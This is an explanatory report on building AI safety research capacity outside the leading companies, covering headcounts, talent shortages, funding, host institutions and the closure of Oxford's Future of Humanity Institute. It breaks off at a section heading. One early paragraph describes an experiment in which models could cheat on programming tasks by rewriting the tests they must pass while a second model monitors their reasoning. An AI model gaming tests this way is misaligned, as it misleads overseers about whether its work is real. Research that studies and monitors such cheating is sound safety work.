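# Building AI safety research capacity outside the leading laboratories: universities, funding and interdisciplinary training

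## Who does AI safety research, and why some of it is done outside the companies

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Technical researchers study how AI models behave and look for ways to correct or contain them. The rest work on governance, meaning the laws, standards, public bodies and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. The leading laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a large part of this work. Universities, non-profit institutes and governments also do it. Recruiting and training people for the field has become a separate occupation, which its practitioners call fieldbuilding.

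Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. A contributor to the forum thread *PSA* of June 2026 gave a typical technical question about this reasoning: can an overseer tell from it that a model is about to misbehave? One way to find out is to give the model programming tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. A second model reads the reasoning to look for cheating, and the researcher counts how many cases it catches.

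In governance, for example, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI by the end of August 2026, on 22 indicators. Most had set up the relevant institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for tasks such as reporting incidents and near misses.

Capabilities research, by contrast, aims mainly to make AI systems more capable. It overlaps with safety research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

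### Four kinds of employer

Only a leading laboratory has its newest models before their release, the full record of how it trained them, and the computers it trained them on. Its safety staff test the models before the company sells them and adjust the training so that the models behave well, but the staff work for a business that earns its money from those models.

A university research group is usually a professor with a handful of doctoral students and assistants. The professor chooses questions that grants will pay for and publishes the results. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the public standing of academics partly to tenure and academic freedom, which protect their independence. Universities also teach, so their research groups train new researchers.

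Independent non-profit institutes rely largely on grants and donations. The Alignment Research Center pursues one ambitious theoretical programme devised by its founder, Paul Christiano, and METR measures what the newest models can do. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, so a good many institutes rely on it for their budgets.

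Government institutes are the newest kind of organisation doing AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does its own research and funds research elsewhere through The Alignment Project. The fund supports about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

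These labels describe who employs a researcher, not who funds the work. OpenAI gives money to the British fund and runs a fellowship for outsiders, so a leading laboratory may be funding a university scientist's research.

### How many people work in the field

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, and the published figures are estimates of varying care. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that around 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice non-profit for which Hilton was writing, has more recently described growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

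The most detailed public tally, from September 2025, gives about 600 technical staff and 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy, in full-time equivalents. Its compiler searched the web for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at the number of relevant staff in each from its team page, LinkedIn entries and publications.

The technical entries, excluding closed organisations and one duplicate, cover roughly 130 people in universities, 90 in large AI companies and 50 in government. Nearly all of those in government work at the UK institute. About 340 more people work in non-profit institutes, training programmes and small safety companies. On this count, people outside the large AI companies outnumber those inside them by about six to one.

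That ratio is implausibly favourable. The tally gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers and OpenAI 15. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the companies for their figures. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, her March 2026 article in Mint, reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of those, 119 were at Anthropic, about three times the tally's number, and Anthropic said that even this figure "materially understates" the truth.

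The two counts used different criteria. Glass.ai included security work, staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people who report software flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. If its count of 373 replaces the tally's figure, the companies' share of technical staff rises from about one in seven to about two in five. That estimate mixes definitions, but it is probably closer to the true share.

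The tally also undercounts universities, because it covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. A computer science professor whose students study the honesty of language models does not appear if the department has no safety centre. Readers pointed out missing Chinese groups, and one said the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the tally. The tally overcounts some governance centres, however, by including almost all of their staff although only part of their work concerns severe risks from AI.

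The tally's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is less reliable than its totals. The compiler used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

Estimates of the field's size depend more on the definition used than on any of these errors. *PSA* argued that almost nobody works directly on superintelligent alignment, which means getting AI systems far more capable than humans to do what people intend. It classed most work on testing, monitoring and understanding present models as indirect. One reply objected that such work counts, and guessed that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment research. When a reader asked Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, how many people work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their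 makers did not intend), he used a broader definition and answered "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished. So the field has a few hundred people on a strict definition and perhaps a few thousand on a broad one. Even the larger figure is small compared with the 11,000 employees of four companies.

### Why do any of it outside?

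The most obvious reason to do some AI safety research outside the companies is that a company studying the dangers of its own product has a commercial interest in finding few of them, or in finding them after the launch. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year, according to Mint, the team no longer existed and both its leaders had left.

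In February 2026 two more researchers publicly resigned. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions. Both accounts are evidence of pressure on what a company chooses to do, but neither describes a company suppressing a result. This is a less serious charge than dishonest science, though it may matter as much for safety.

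Outside research is also needed to check companies' claims about how safe their models are, because readers who cannot repeat the tests have to take those claims on trust. For example, three companies told Olson that the headcount was too low, but none would give her a better figure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). If the companies write both the standards and the test reports, people outside them need the skill to read both critically. Chesterman and Loy see this as a natural role for universities, which they want to counterbalance private interests by judging the quality of research and insisting that others can reproduce it.

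I think the third reason is the least appreciated outside the field. OpenAI itself has made the case for it, which is unexpected from a company.

 

Outside researchers can take up problems that no company has chosen. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe for everyone. "Independent research remains essential," the company said in the statement, which Business Today reported, because outside teams can explore ideas that fit no one organisation's plans. OpenAI also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as models grow. The argument is more credible because OpenAI is conceding that its own agenda leaves some ideas out, although any company announcing a gift will speak well of the recipients.

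*PSA* gives a short list of those working directly on superintelligent alignment: the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people in universities or working alone. Most of these are outside the AI companies.

### What outsiders cannot easily do

In the same statement, OpenAI gives the main argument for doing this research inside the companies, which is that leading laboratories are uniquely placed to do work that depends on very large computing budgets and the most advanced models. Chesterman and Loy, writing from the universities' side, agree that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and say they should not try. They also acknowledge that this weakens the case for outside checking, since academics struggle to reproduce or contest results about systems whose workings are secret.

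Research done outside the companies can come too late, as when a group spends a year on a model that its maker has since replaced. It can also miss the behaviour that matters, if that behaviour appears only in models more capable than the ones outsiders can study. Companies restrict access to their newest models, and outsiders may not know which problems the staff inside are seeing. One contributor to *PSA* remarked that people in the laboratories probably hold relevant private information but also have distorting incentives. Another regretted that company staff who make commercial models more honest learn useful lessons and do not publish them.

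One objection to working on neglected problems is that companies may have passed them over for good reason. A contributor to the same thread argued that theoretical alignment is in a slump because its link to present language models is hard to see, and that progress will come from trial and error on real systems. A defender of the Alignment Research Center replied that its methods are meant for language models, and that the project is riskier than incremental work but has a larger possible reward. Others doubted that lessons from present models will carry over to far more capable ones, which would make access to the best current models less useful than the companies suppose.

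How much the lack of access limits outside research therefore depends on the question. The assessment of 24 countries needed only public information. A mathematical result about oversight needs little computing power. A university can run the chain-of-thought experiment on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, but then has to argue that the result holds for stronger models. Outside researchers cannot study how a leading laboratory's newest model changed during training unless the company cooperates.

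### Some terms, and the order of the work

A research fellowship is a paid programme, usually lasting two to six months, in which a newcomer does a research project under a mentor but doesn't earn a degree. The mentor is an experienced researcher who sets or approves the project and supervises it. For example, the fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced for outside researchers runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and fellows receive a stipend, access to OpenAI's models and technical support, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships across the field will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 tally.

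A placement rate is the share of a programme's graduates who later hold a job of a stated kind, so it means little unless one knows which jobs qualify. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, a placement rate of about 14%. But the same page puts the entire field at just over a thousand people in 2025, which would make BlueDot's graduates most of the field. Either the field has grown very fast since then, or BlueDot's graduates hold many jobs that the headcounts leave out.

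The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, or the same jobs, without the programme. Some of BlueDot's 1,000 would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes, for illustration, that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter it. In that case, some 909 would have entered regardless, and the other 91 did so because of the courses. With an effect of 1%, the courses would account for 10 careers, and with 50%, for 333. The placement rate is 14% in every case.

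The tasks in building research capacity outside the companies come in a fairly fixed order. Organisers first have to find out which kinds of people are scarce, choose a host institution, and raise money that lasts as long as the careers it is meant to support. They then have to provide computing power and access to models. Until these are in place, it makes little sense to select recruits, teach them to do research, and bring in people from mathematics, philosophy, social science, law and policy. Once the first cohorts leave, organisers have to learn where they went, persuade some of them to stay in universities and public institutes, and test whether the programme changed anyone's career.

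## Finding out which people are in short supply

If fellowships train some 2,000 new researchers in 2026, a programme that trains another 50 of the same kind may add very little. Newcomers need mentors. They also need research managers, who help technical researchers stay focused and productive, according to 80,000 Hours. Their organisations need operations staff to handle contracts, hiring and salaries. The field also needs founders to start those organisations, grantmakers to decide which ones to fund, and policy specialists to bring the results to government. A shortage in one role can leave people in the others without work, so anyone designing a course should first find out which role is scarce.

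Suppose that 2,000 people finish research fellowships in a year and that employers have money for 500 junior posts. Suppose also that 150 senior researchers can each take on two new juniors a year before their supervision suffers. That makes 300 mentor places, so employers can fill only 300 of the 500 posts. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, though the first is close to published estimates.

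| Change | Graduates | Funded openings | Mentor places | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 more graduates | 2,200 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Money for 100 more openings | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 50 more mentors | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| A new fellowship that trains 50 people and occupies 10 mentors | 2,050 | 500 | 280 | 280 |

In this example, training more graduates does not increase the number of posts filled, though some of the extra graduates may take jobs that others would have got. The new fellowship lowers the number filled, because it uses mentors whom employers needed. However, the example treats graduates as interchangeable. Those who can work unsupervised from their first day need no mentor, so employers could hire up to 200 of them on top of the 300. A programme that trained people to that level would add capacity despite the surplus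 of other graduates.

### What employers report

In the last quarter of 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from laboratories, non-profit institutes, safety companies, think tanks, funding organisations and government bodies. Technical organisations told him they had too few senior people to supervise the many talented juniors entering the field. More money does not solve this quickly, since each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Employers therefore look for recruits who can work almost alone, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague they know over credentials, interviews or publications. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

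Teichman's findings on governance rest on fewer interviews. Employers in this field wanted people with policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and employers thought people learn much of this only by working in government.

MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. It also trains junior researchers and asks readers for donations, so it has an interest in showing that its training is needed. Its finding that juniors are plentiful is more believable because it runs against that interest, but the same can't be said of its finding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. When a reader asked how accurate the employers' forecasts in its 2024 report had proved, MATS replied that it had not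 formally checked.

MATS has more people willing to mentor than it accepts. According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), applications from would-be mentors were growing by half each year. MATS accepted all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. It may still be short of people who mentor well, or of money and staff to support them. Each shortage needs a different remedy, so it would help anyone planning to train mentors to know why MATS rejected these applicants.

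*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Weronika Żurek, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence. In late April 2026, Żurek gathered the posts and documents she could find on hiring needs from about the previous three years. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, the same range that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, had published earlier that month. Neither source includes a count for each programme, so both figures may come from one estimate.

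Żurek concludes that more research training would still help if it drew on senior people or filled particular gaps. She writes that research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one does not have to be an outstanding researcher. Security is another gap. Nearly half of the positions at AI laboratories on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, yet very few programmes teach them.

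Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. The pool for jobs is narrower still, because they are often in Washington or Brussels and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. She is least certain about this part of her review, because governance employers publish almost nothing about their needs.

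She had worked in AI safety for only four months, and she warns that much of her material comes from a few organisations, especially MATS. She relies largely on Teichman's interviews for her finding that mentors are in short supply, so her review adds little independent support for it.

### Why most entry programmes produce researchers

Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships, which produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates, and about seven for everyone else, which produce around 300. They estimate that the existing options lead to only five to ten hires of fieldbuilding generalists a year. Aspiring researchers can take a known series of courses and fellowships, each of which gives employers some evidence of ability, while aspiring programme managers typically run a student group and then hope that somebody will hire them. Employers do not want to give important operational jobs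 to untested people, who have few places to show what they can do.

The arrangement also affects who stays, because fellowships select for research skill. A capable organiser with average research skill either fails to get in or trains for a job that suits them less well. Organisations later draw their leaders from the people who got through. Żurek doubts that this works well, because excellent researchers are not necessarily good managers or strategists.

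The case for hiring researchers as managers is that a manager who understands the research sets better priorities, and that teaching a researcher to manage is easier than teaching a career manager the mathematics. This argument is strong for people who direct research but weak for those who run the accounts. Kairos and Constellation similarly argue that finance, legal and personnel staff can come from outside with no background in AI safety, but that people who manage programmes or recruit researchers need to know the field. The two organisations had an interest in making this argument, because their article also announced a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists. They relied on their own hiring experience and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, not on a survey.

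The design of a training programme depends a good deal on how long newcomers need to learn the field. Żurek thinks that even a junior fieldbuilder needs a deep understanding of the risks, a wide network and knowledge that cannot be gained in any other field. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* disagreed, saying that for most generalist jobs a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgment takes years to develop. If they are right, it makes more sense to recruit experienced managers and give them a short course than to train young enthusiasts from scratch. Żurek told one reader that experienced fieldbuilders exist elsewhere, but that she knew of no community or common job title through which to find them. Another reader was unconvinced and pointed out that environmental, labour and health movements already employ tens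 of thousands of organisers.

It is less clear that founders are in short supply. Kidd argues that a shortage of founders and training programmes is the main limit on the field's growth. He reports that the number of researchers is growing by 25% a year, which would make the field about six times larger in eight years, and he would like it to become 10 to 100 times larger in that time. Missing his target would not show that too few people are willing to start organisations. One critic replied that the large existing employers could take on a great many people. Kidd, a founder himself, describes his essay as "a lot of hot takes", and Żurek found no solid evidence either way.

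### Telling a shortage from a hiring problem

When an employer complains of a shortage, the cause may be that hardly anyone can do the job, that hardly anyone will do it for the pay, or that the employer cannot recognise those who could. Training more people mainly addresses the first cause. To help tell these causes apart, researchers can record how long vacancies stay open, how often employers advertise them again, how many qualified applicants there are for each hire, and why searches fail.

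The number of applications alone is a poor guide to which people are in short supply. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on 25 interviews, received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Kairos and Constellation report that posts outside research often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements, while research posts attract dozens of qualified people. Yet a hiring manager interviewed for the 2026 article regularly saw at least 20 candidates in each round who looked ready to advance. At another organisation, people with impressive operational careers did badly in work trials, and a less obvious candidate did best. Employers who count qualified applicants by reading CVs may therefore include people who would do badly in the job and miss others who would do well.

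Long vacancies are also an ambiguous sign of a shortage, because they can partly reflect how an employer hires. The interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests and a trial.

Of the four observations, the reasons why searches fail are the most informative and the hardest to get. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional competence. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five professionals from other fields had seen job descriptions that combined several unrelated functions, and there may be nobody who fits such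 a post. However, 18 of the 25 interviewees were trying to enter the field, and most of those 18 had come forward after an earlier article by the same authors. People frustrated by the hiring process were probably more likely to respond.

The dispute over whether grantmakers are in short supply shows how much the answer can depend on how an employer organises its work. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), by a Coefficient Giving staff member, reported that the funder often hired fewer people than planned and had just extended a deadline for lack of applications. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

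Readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. Marcus Abramovitch divided an estimated 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which he considered a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded, and that finding founders for new projects takes far longer than reading applications. The writer Scott Alexander asked why another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could hire temporary grantmakers who directed millions of dollars after a month or two of study. Others suggested less thorough investigations or part-time outside reviewers, whom funders in other fields commonly use.

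Coefficient Giving seems unable to fill its posts, but it also chose a method that takes a lot of staff time per grant. In reply to Alexander, lukeprog said that recent graduates had done the job well, but that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Beyond that number, the limit on grantmaking is again a shortage of supervisors.

Some shortages don't show up as vacancies. Żurek notes that when an organisation cannot find a director, a researcher may take the job out of duty, which ends the search without solving the problem. Anyone building research capacity who asks employers about their recent searches should therefore also ask who is doing a job they did not want.

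### Hiring engineers who already have the skills

Another way to fill a gap is to look for people whom a different industry has already trained. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in IT consultancies, with funding from Coefficient Giving. They found firms through a business database, the affiliations listed on machine learning papers, web searches and their own contacts. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine learning services. Together, those 403 had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn.

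Two reviewers then read 585 CVs and identified 153 people who could, for example, build and train a language model from scratch. The researchers checked keyword searches and language models against these judgments, and combined three of each in a statistical model that allows for different methods making the same mistakes. This produced an estimate of 1,121 qualified people across all the firms, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 tally of the field.

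The estimate is rough because such people are rare, about one employee in 2,900. The combined method wrongly accepts about 7% of unqualified people, so as a simple yes-or-no test of 3.27 million employees, it would wrongly select some 240,000. Schons and colleagues correct for this by assuming in advance how common the skill is, from 10% of staff in firms with fewer than 100 people to 0.1% in firms with more than 10,000, and the total depends heavily on those assumptions. When they applied the method to Anthropic, it found nine machine learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which they call implausibly low. The study is more useful for deciding where to look. Firms with fewer than 1,000 staff account for about half of the estimated total, although they employ a tiny share of the 3.27 million.

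The researchers also tested some firms directly. They approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the 403, and received 20 applications. Eight firms did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each had to take an existing research program, add a method for making a model forget selected information, and test it. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Two firms worked for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. The trial establishes that some consultancies can do this kind of work well, though a sample of eight self-selected firms can't show how common they are.

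Even the competent firms wanted a senior alignment researcher to set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the research. Consultancies could therefore ease a shortage of engineers, but they would still need senior researchers, the people Teichman's interviewees found scarcest. They might need less of those researchers' time if one can direct a whole team that already works well together.

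### What AI research agents change

Before a new programme has its first graduates, AI agents that write code and run experiments could change which people are scarce. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers got much more out of these agents than beginners, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Beginners often accepted what the agent produced, and others had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and judge results.

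MATS calls researchers who quickly carry out experiments on an established agenda "Iterators", and those who create new lines of research "Connectors". When interviewed, employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents take over more of the daily experimental work. These are employers' forecasts, and nobody has yet checked how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

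Schons and colleagues also gave their three-day task to AI agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each, and every attempt scored between 30% and 40%, below the 50% needed for even a conditional recommendation. Most attempts produced usable code, but few ran the method to completion and none included the final evaluation. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

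If agents did two fifths of the junior work in the worked example, openings would fall from 500 to 300. The number of mentor places would then no longer limit hiring, so training more mentors would fill no extra posts that year. But today's juniors are the main source of future mentors. If employers stop hiring beginners because agents are cheaper, they will have fewer experienced people to check the agents' work some years from now. That is a reason to keep training some juniors even when few employers want them, and to give them early practice in judging results.

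Outside auditing could also raise demand for experienced people. Coefficient Giving already lists specialised third-party auditors among the projects it wants founders for. Laws requiring independent audits of AI companies would create jobs even without philanthropic funding. Auditors would have to design tests, recognise when a company's evidence is weak and defend that judgment to the company, so beginners could fill few of these jobs without experienced supervisors.

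## Choosing where to put researchers: a department, a doctoral centre or an independent institute

An organiser can place new researchers and their supervisors in a university department, an independent institute or a doctoral training centre, which recruits PhD students in yearly cohorts and teaches them together. The choice is hard to undo, because the host usually signs the employment contracts and holds the grants. The table gives the usual consequences of each choice, though individual universities and institutes vary.

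| | Centre in a department | Doctoral training centre | Independent institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | University awards them | Every student works towards a PhD | None without a university partner |
| Speed of hiring | Slow: department and university both approve | One intake a year | As fast as the director and board allow |
| Pay | University grades | Fixed stipend | Institute decides, within its budget |
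| Overhead | University keeps part of most grants | Host university runs the administration | Institute buys its own administration or pays another charity for it |
| Length of posts | Permanent for tenured professors, a few years for most others | About four years | As long as the money lasts |
| Choice of topics | Professors choose what grants will pay for | Students choose within set themes | Director and funders choose |
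| If the founder leaves | A colleague has to take over | University appoints a new director | Board finds a successor, and funders may reconsider |

The power to grant degrees matters most to people who want academic careers, because universities rarely appoint professors without doctorates. It matters less to future engineers. According to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, a guide for applicants to its doctorate in safe AI, many careers in AI don't require a PhD.

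Overhead is what the host charges a grant for buildings, accounts, legal advice and personnel work. Suppose a funder gives $1 million and the host adds 40% to the direct cost of the research. The researchers can then spend about $714,000 ($1 million divided by 1.4). If the host adds 10%, they can spend about $909,000. Both rates are assumptions, and an independent institute may have to use some of the extra $195,000 to pay for its own offices and lawyers.

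### A centre inside a department

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016 with about $5.6 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. His founding colleagues were professors at Berkeley and other American universities who already had their own research groups. The centre's doctoral students at Berkeley enter through an ordinary department, usually computer science, and work under a professor who belongs to the centre. They receive the same degree as other doctoral students in that department.

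A grant goes further under this arrangement because the university already pays the professors, so most of the money can go to students, postdoctoral researchers and a small office. Tenure also lets professors work on unfashionable problems. However, the centre can grow only as fast as its professors can take on students and the department will admit them. Nine years after its founding, it had perhaps 18 technical staff. If Russell left, his tenured colleagues and their students would keep their places, but one of those colleagues would have to be willing to run the centre and raise its money.

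### A doctoral training centre

In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, awarded £117 million to 12 doctoral training centres in AI, an average of £9.75 million each. The University of York announced one of them, SAINTS, in *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). It was set up to study how to keep increasingly autonomous systems safe throughout their working lives. SAINTS plans to recruit about 12 students each September from 2024, and 60 in all. A full-time doctorate there takes four years, so the first students should finish in 2028, five years after the award, and the last in 2032.

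The centre's students come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, economics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology. Those who cannot program attend a boot camp before the first term. All students spend much of the first six months in taught courses and teamwork, with group and individual assessments. The courses cover the technical, legal, ethical and social sides of AI safety. After that, students spend more time on team research and their own theses. They work together in York's Institute for Safe Autonomy but can also use their home departments' facilities. The centre has more than thirty partners, including companies, regulators and charities, some of which host students on placements.

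In 2026–27, students who qualify for home fees receive a tax-free £31,000 a year under the TechExpert pilot scheme, according to the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. International students receive £21,000. The higher stipend is a large improvement on the minimum of £19,237 that York advertised for 2025, but international students receive £10,000 less than home students for the same work. UKRI also limits the number of international places, which is a handicap in a field where recruitment is worldwide.

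A yearly intake responds slowly to a shortage. Applications for 2026 closed on 7 January, and the next competition opens in November or December 2026, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Someone who decided in February 2026 to apply would start in September 2027, 19 months later. The centre also needs supervisors years before any of its own graduates can supervise.

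After receiving an offer, students agree their projects with supervisors within the centre's two themes. The first covers how to test, retrain and monitor a system as its surroundings change, and the second covers oversight and the transfer of control between people and machines. York's suggested reading includes a survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety and a paper on designing a safe system for treating sepsis. Many graduates may become experts in the safety of particular products, such as vehicles or medical software. This is useful work, but a funder who wants researchers on the alignment of very capable general models should not count on all 60.

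The main advantage of a doctoral centre is that its grant commits money to whole cohorts, so a new director could take over without interrupting anyone's stipend. The risk is that when the grant ends, the university has to win another one or stop recruiting.

### How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 despite having money, well-known researchers and Oxford's name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, at first for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) tells its history from the inside in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is not unbiased. He portrays the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, unfavourably, and the faculty might well dispute parts of his account.

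Oxford was a good host for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the beginning. Academic funders prefer subjects that have a track record and clearly belong to a discipline, and FHI's subjects had neither advantage. James Martin gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 through the interdisciplinary school he had endowed at Oxford. Even so, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years. They did some less relevant work to bring in money, and outside faculty members on appointment panels influenced whom the institute could hire.

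FHI found it much easier to raise money after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the risks of advanced AI, in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It also paid for doctoral students, who studied for ordinary Oxford degrees in subjects from law to zoology.

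The larger budget did not let FHI hire freely. The faculty had little administrative capacity for recruitment, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy, which is a severe handicap for an institute working on AI. Even after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took reading and writing 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

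The freeze did more damage because of how the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) employed researchers. The university made dismissal almost impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. That let it take chances on unusual people. But an institute with 40 researchers on those terms would have to replace about 28 every two or three years to stay the same size, so if it couldn't hire, it would shrink quickly even without dismissals. Lead researchers and most of the promising junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

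Sandberg also blames FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging several times how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages, and keeping an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. I doubt that better relations alone would have saved FHI, since a faculty with too few administrators can't process appointments for a 40-person institute, however friendly the two are. But they might have helped FHI move to a larger part of the university or persuade the faculty to spend some of the £13.3 million on administrators.

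### The group that left Oxford in time

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and grew into its largest team. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, three years before FHI closed. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives the immediate cause as DeepMind's offer of a senior post to Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder and director. Oxford told the group that he could not hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford one.

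Both accounts may be true. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit because of the "much lower administrative overhead", and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. When it published its announcement, it still needed the university's approval for several staff to take part, which was a reason to be tactful. Sandberg no longer had to be tactful because he was writing after the closure.

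The move took several months. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group and its predecessors for five years, became acting director, while Dafoe became president and kept an advisory role. The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to act as fiscal sponsor, an established charity that gives a new group a legal home and handles much of its administration. GovAI also raised $3.8 million. Garfinkel reported in the 2021 annual review that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design.

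When GovAI left the university, it lost some of its contact with Oxford's departments of politics and computer science. It had praised these growing links in its report for 2020. It kept some contact by staying in the city, in the same building as FHI. A group that leaves a university can therefore keep informal contact with its former colleagues, although it can no longer appoint them or enrol their students.

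After Dafoe took his new job, a reader asked how GovAI could do impartial research on regulating AI companies with a DeepMind employee among its leaders. GovAI replied that it planned a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest. Its published policy at the time also ruled out money from private companies. Dafoe later stepped back further, and GovAI now lists him as an affiliate who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Garfinkel still leads the institute, according to GovAI's history. GovAI survived its founder's departure because he left in stages and his successor already knew the work.

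### An independent institute built for speed

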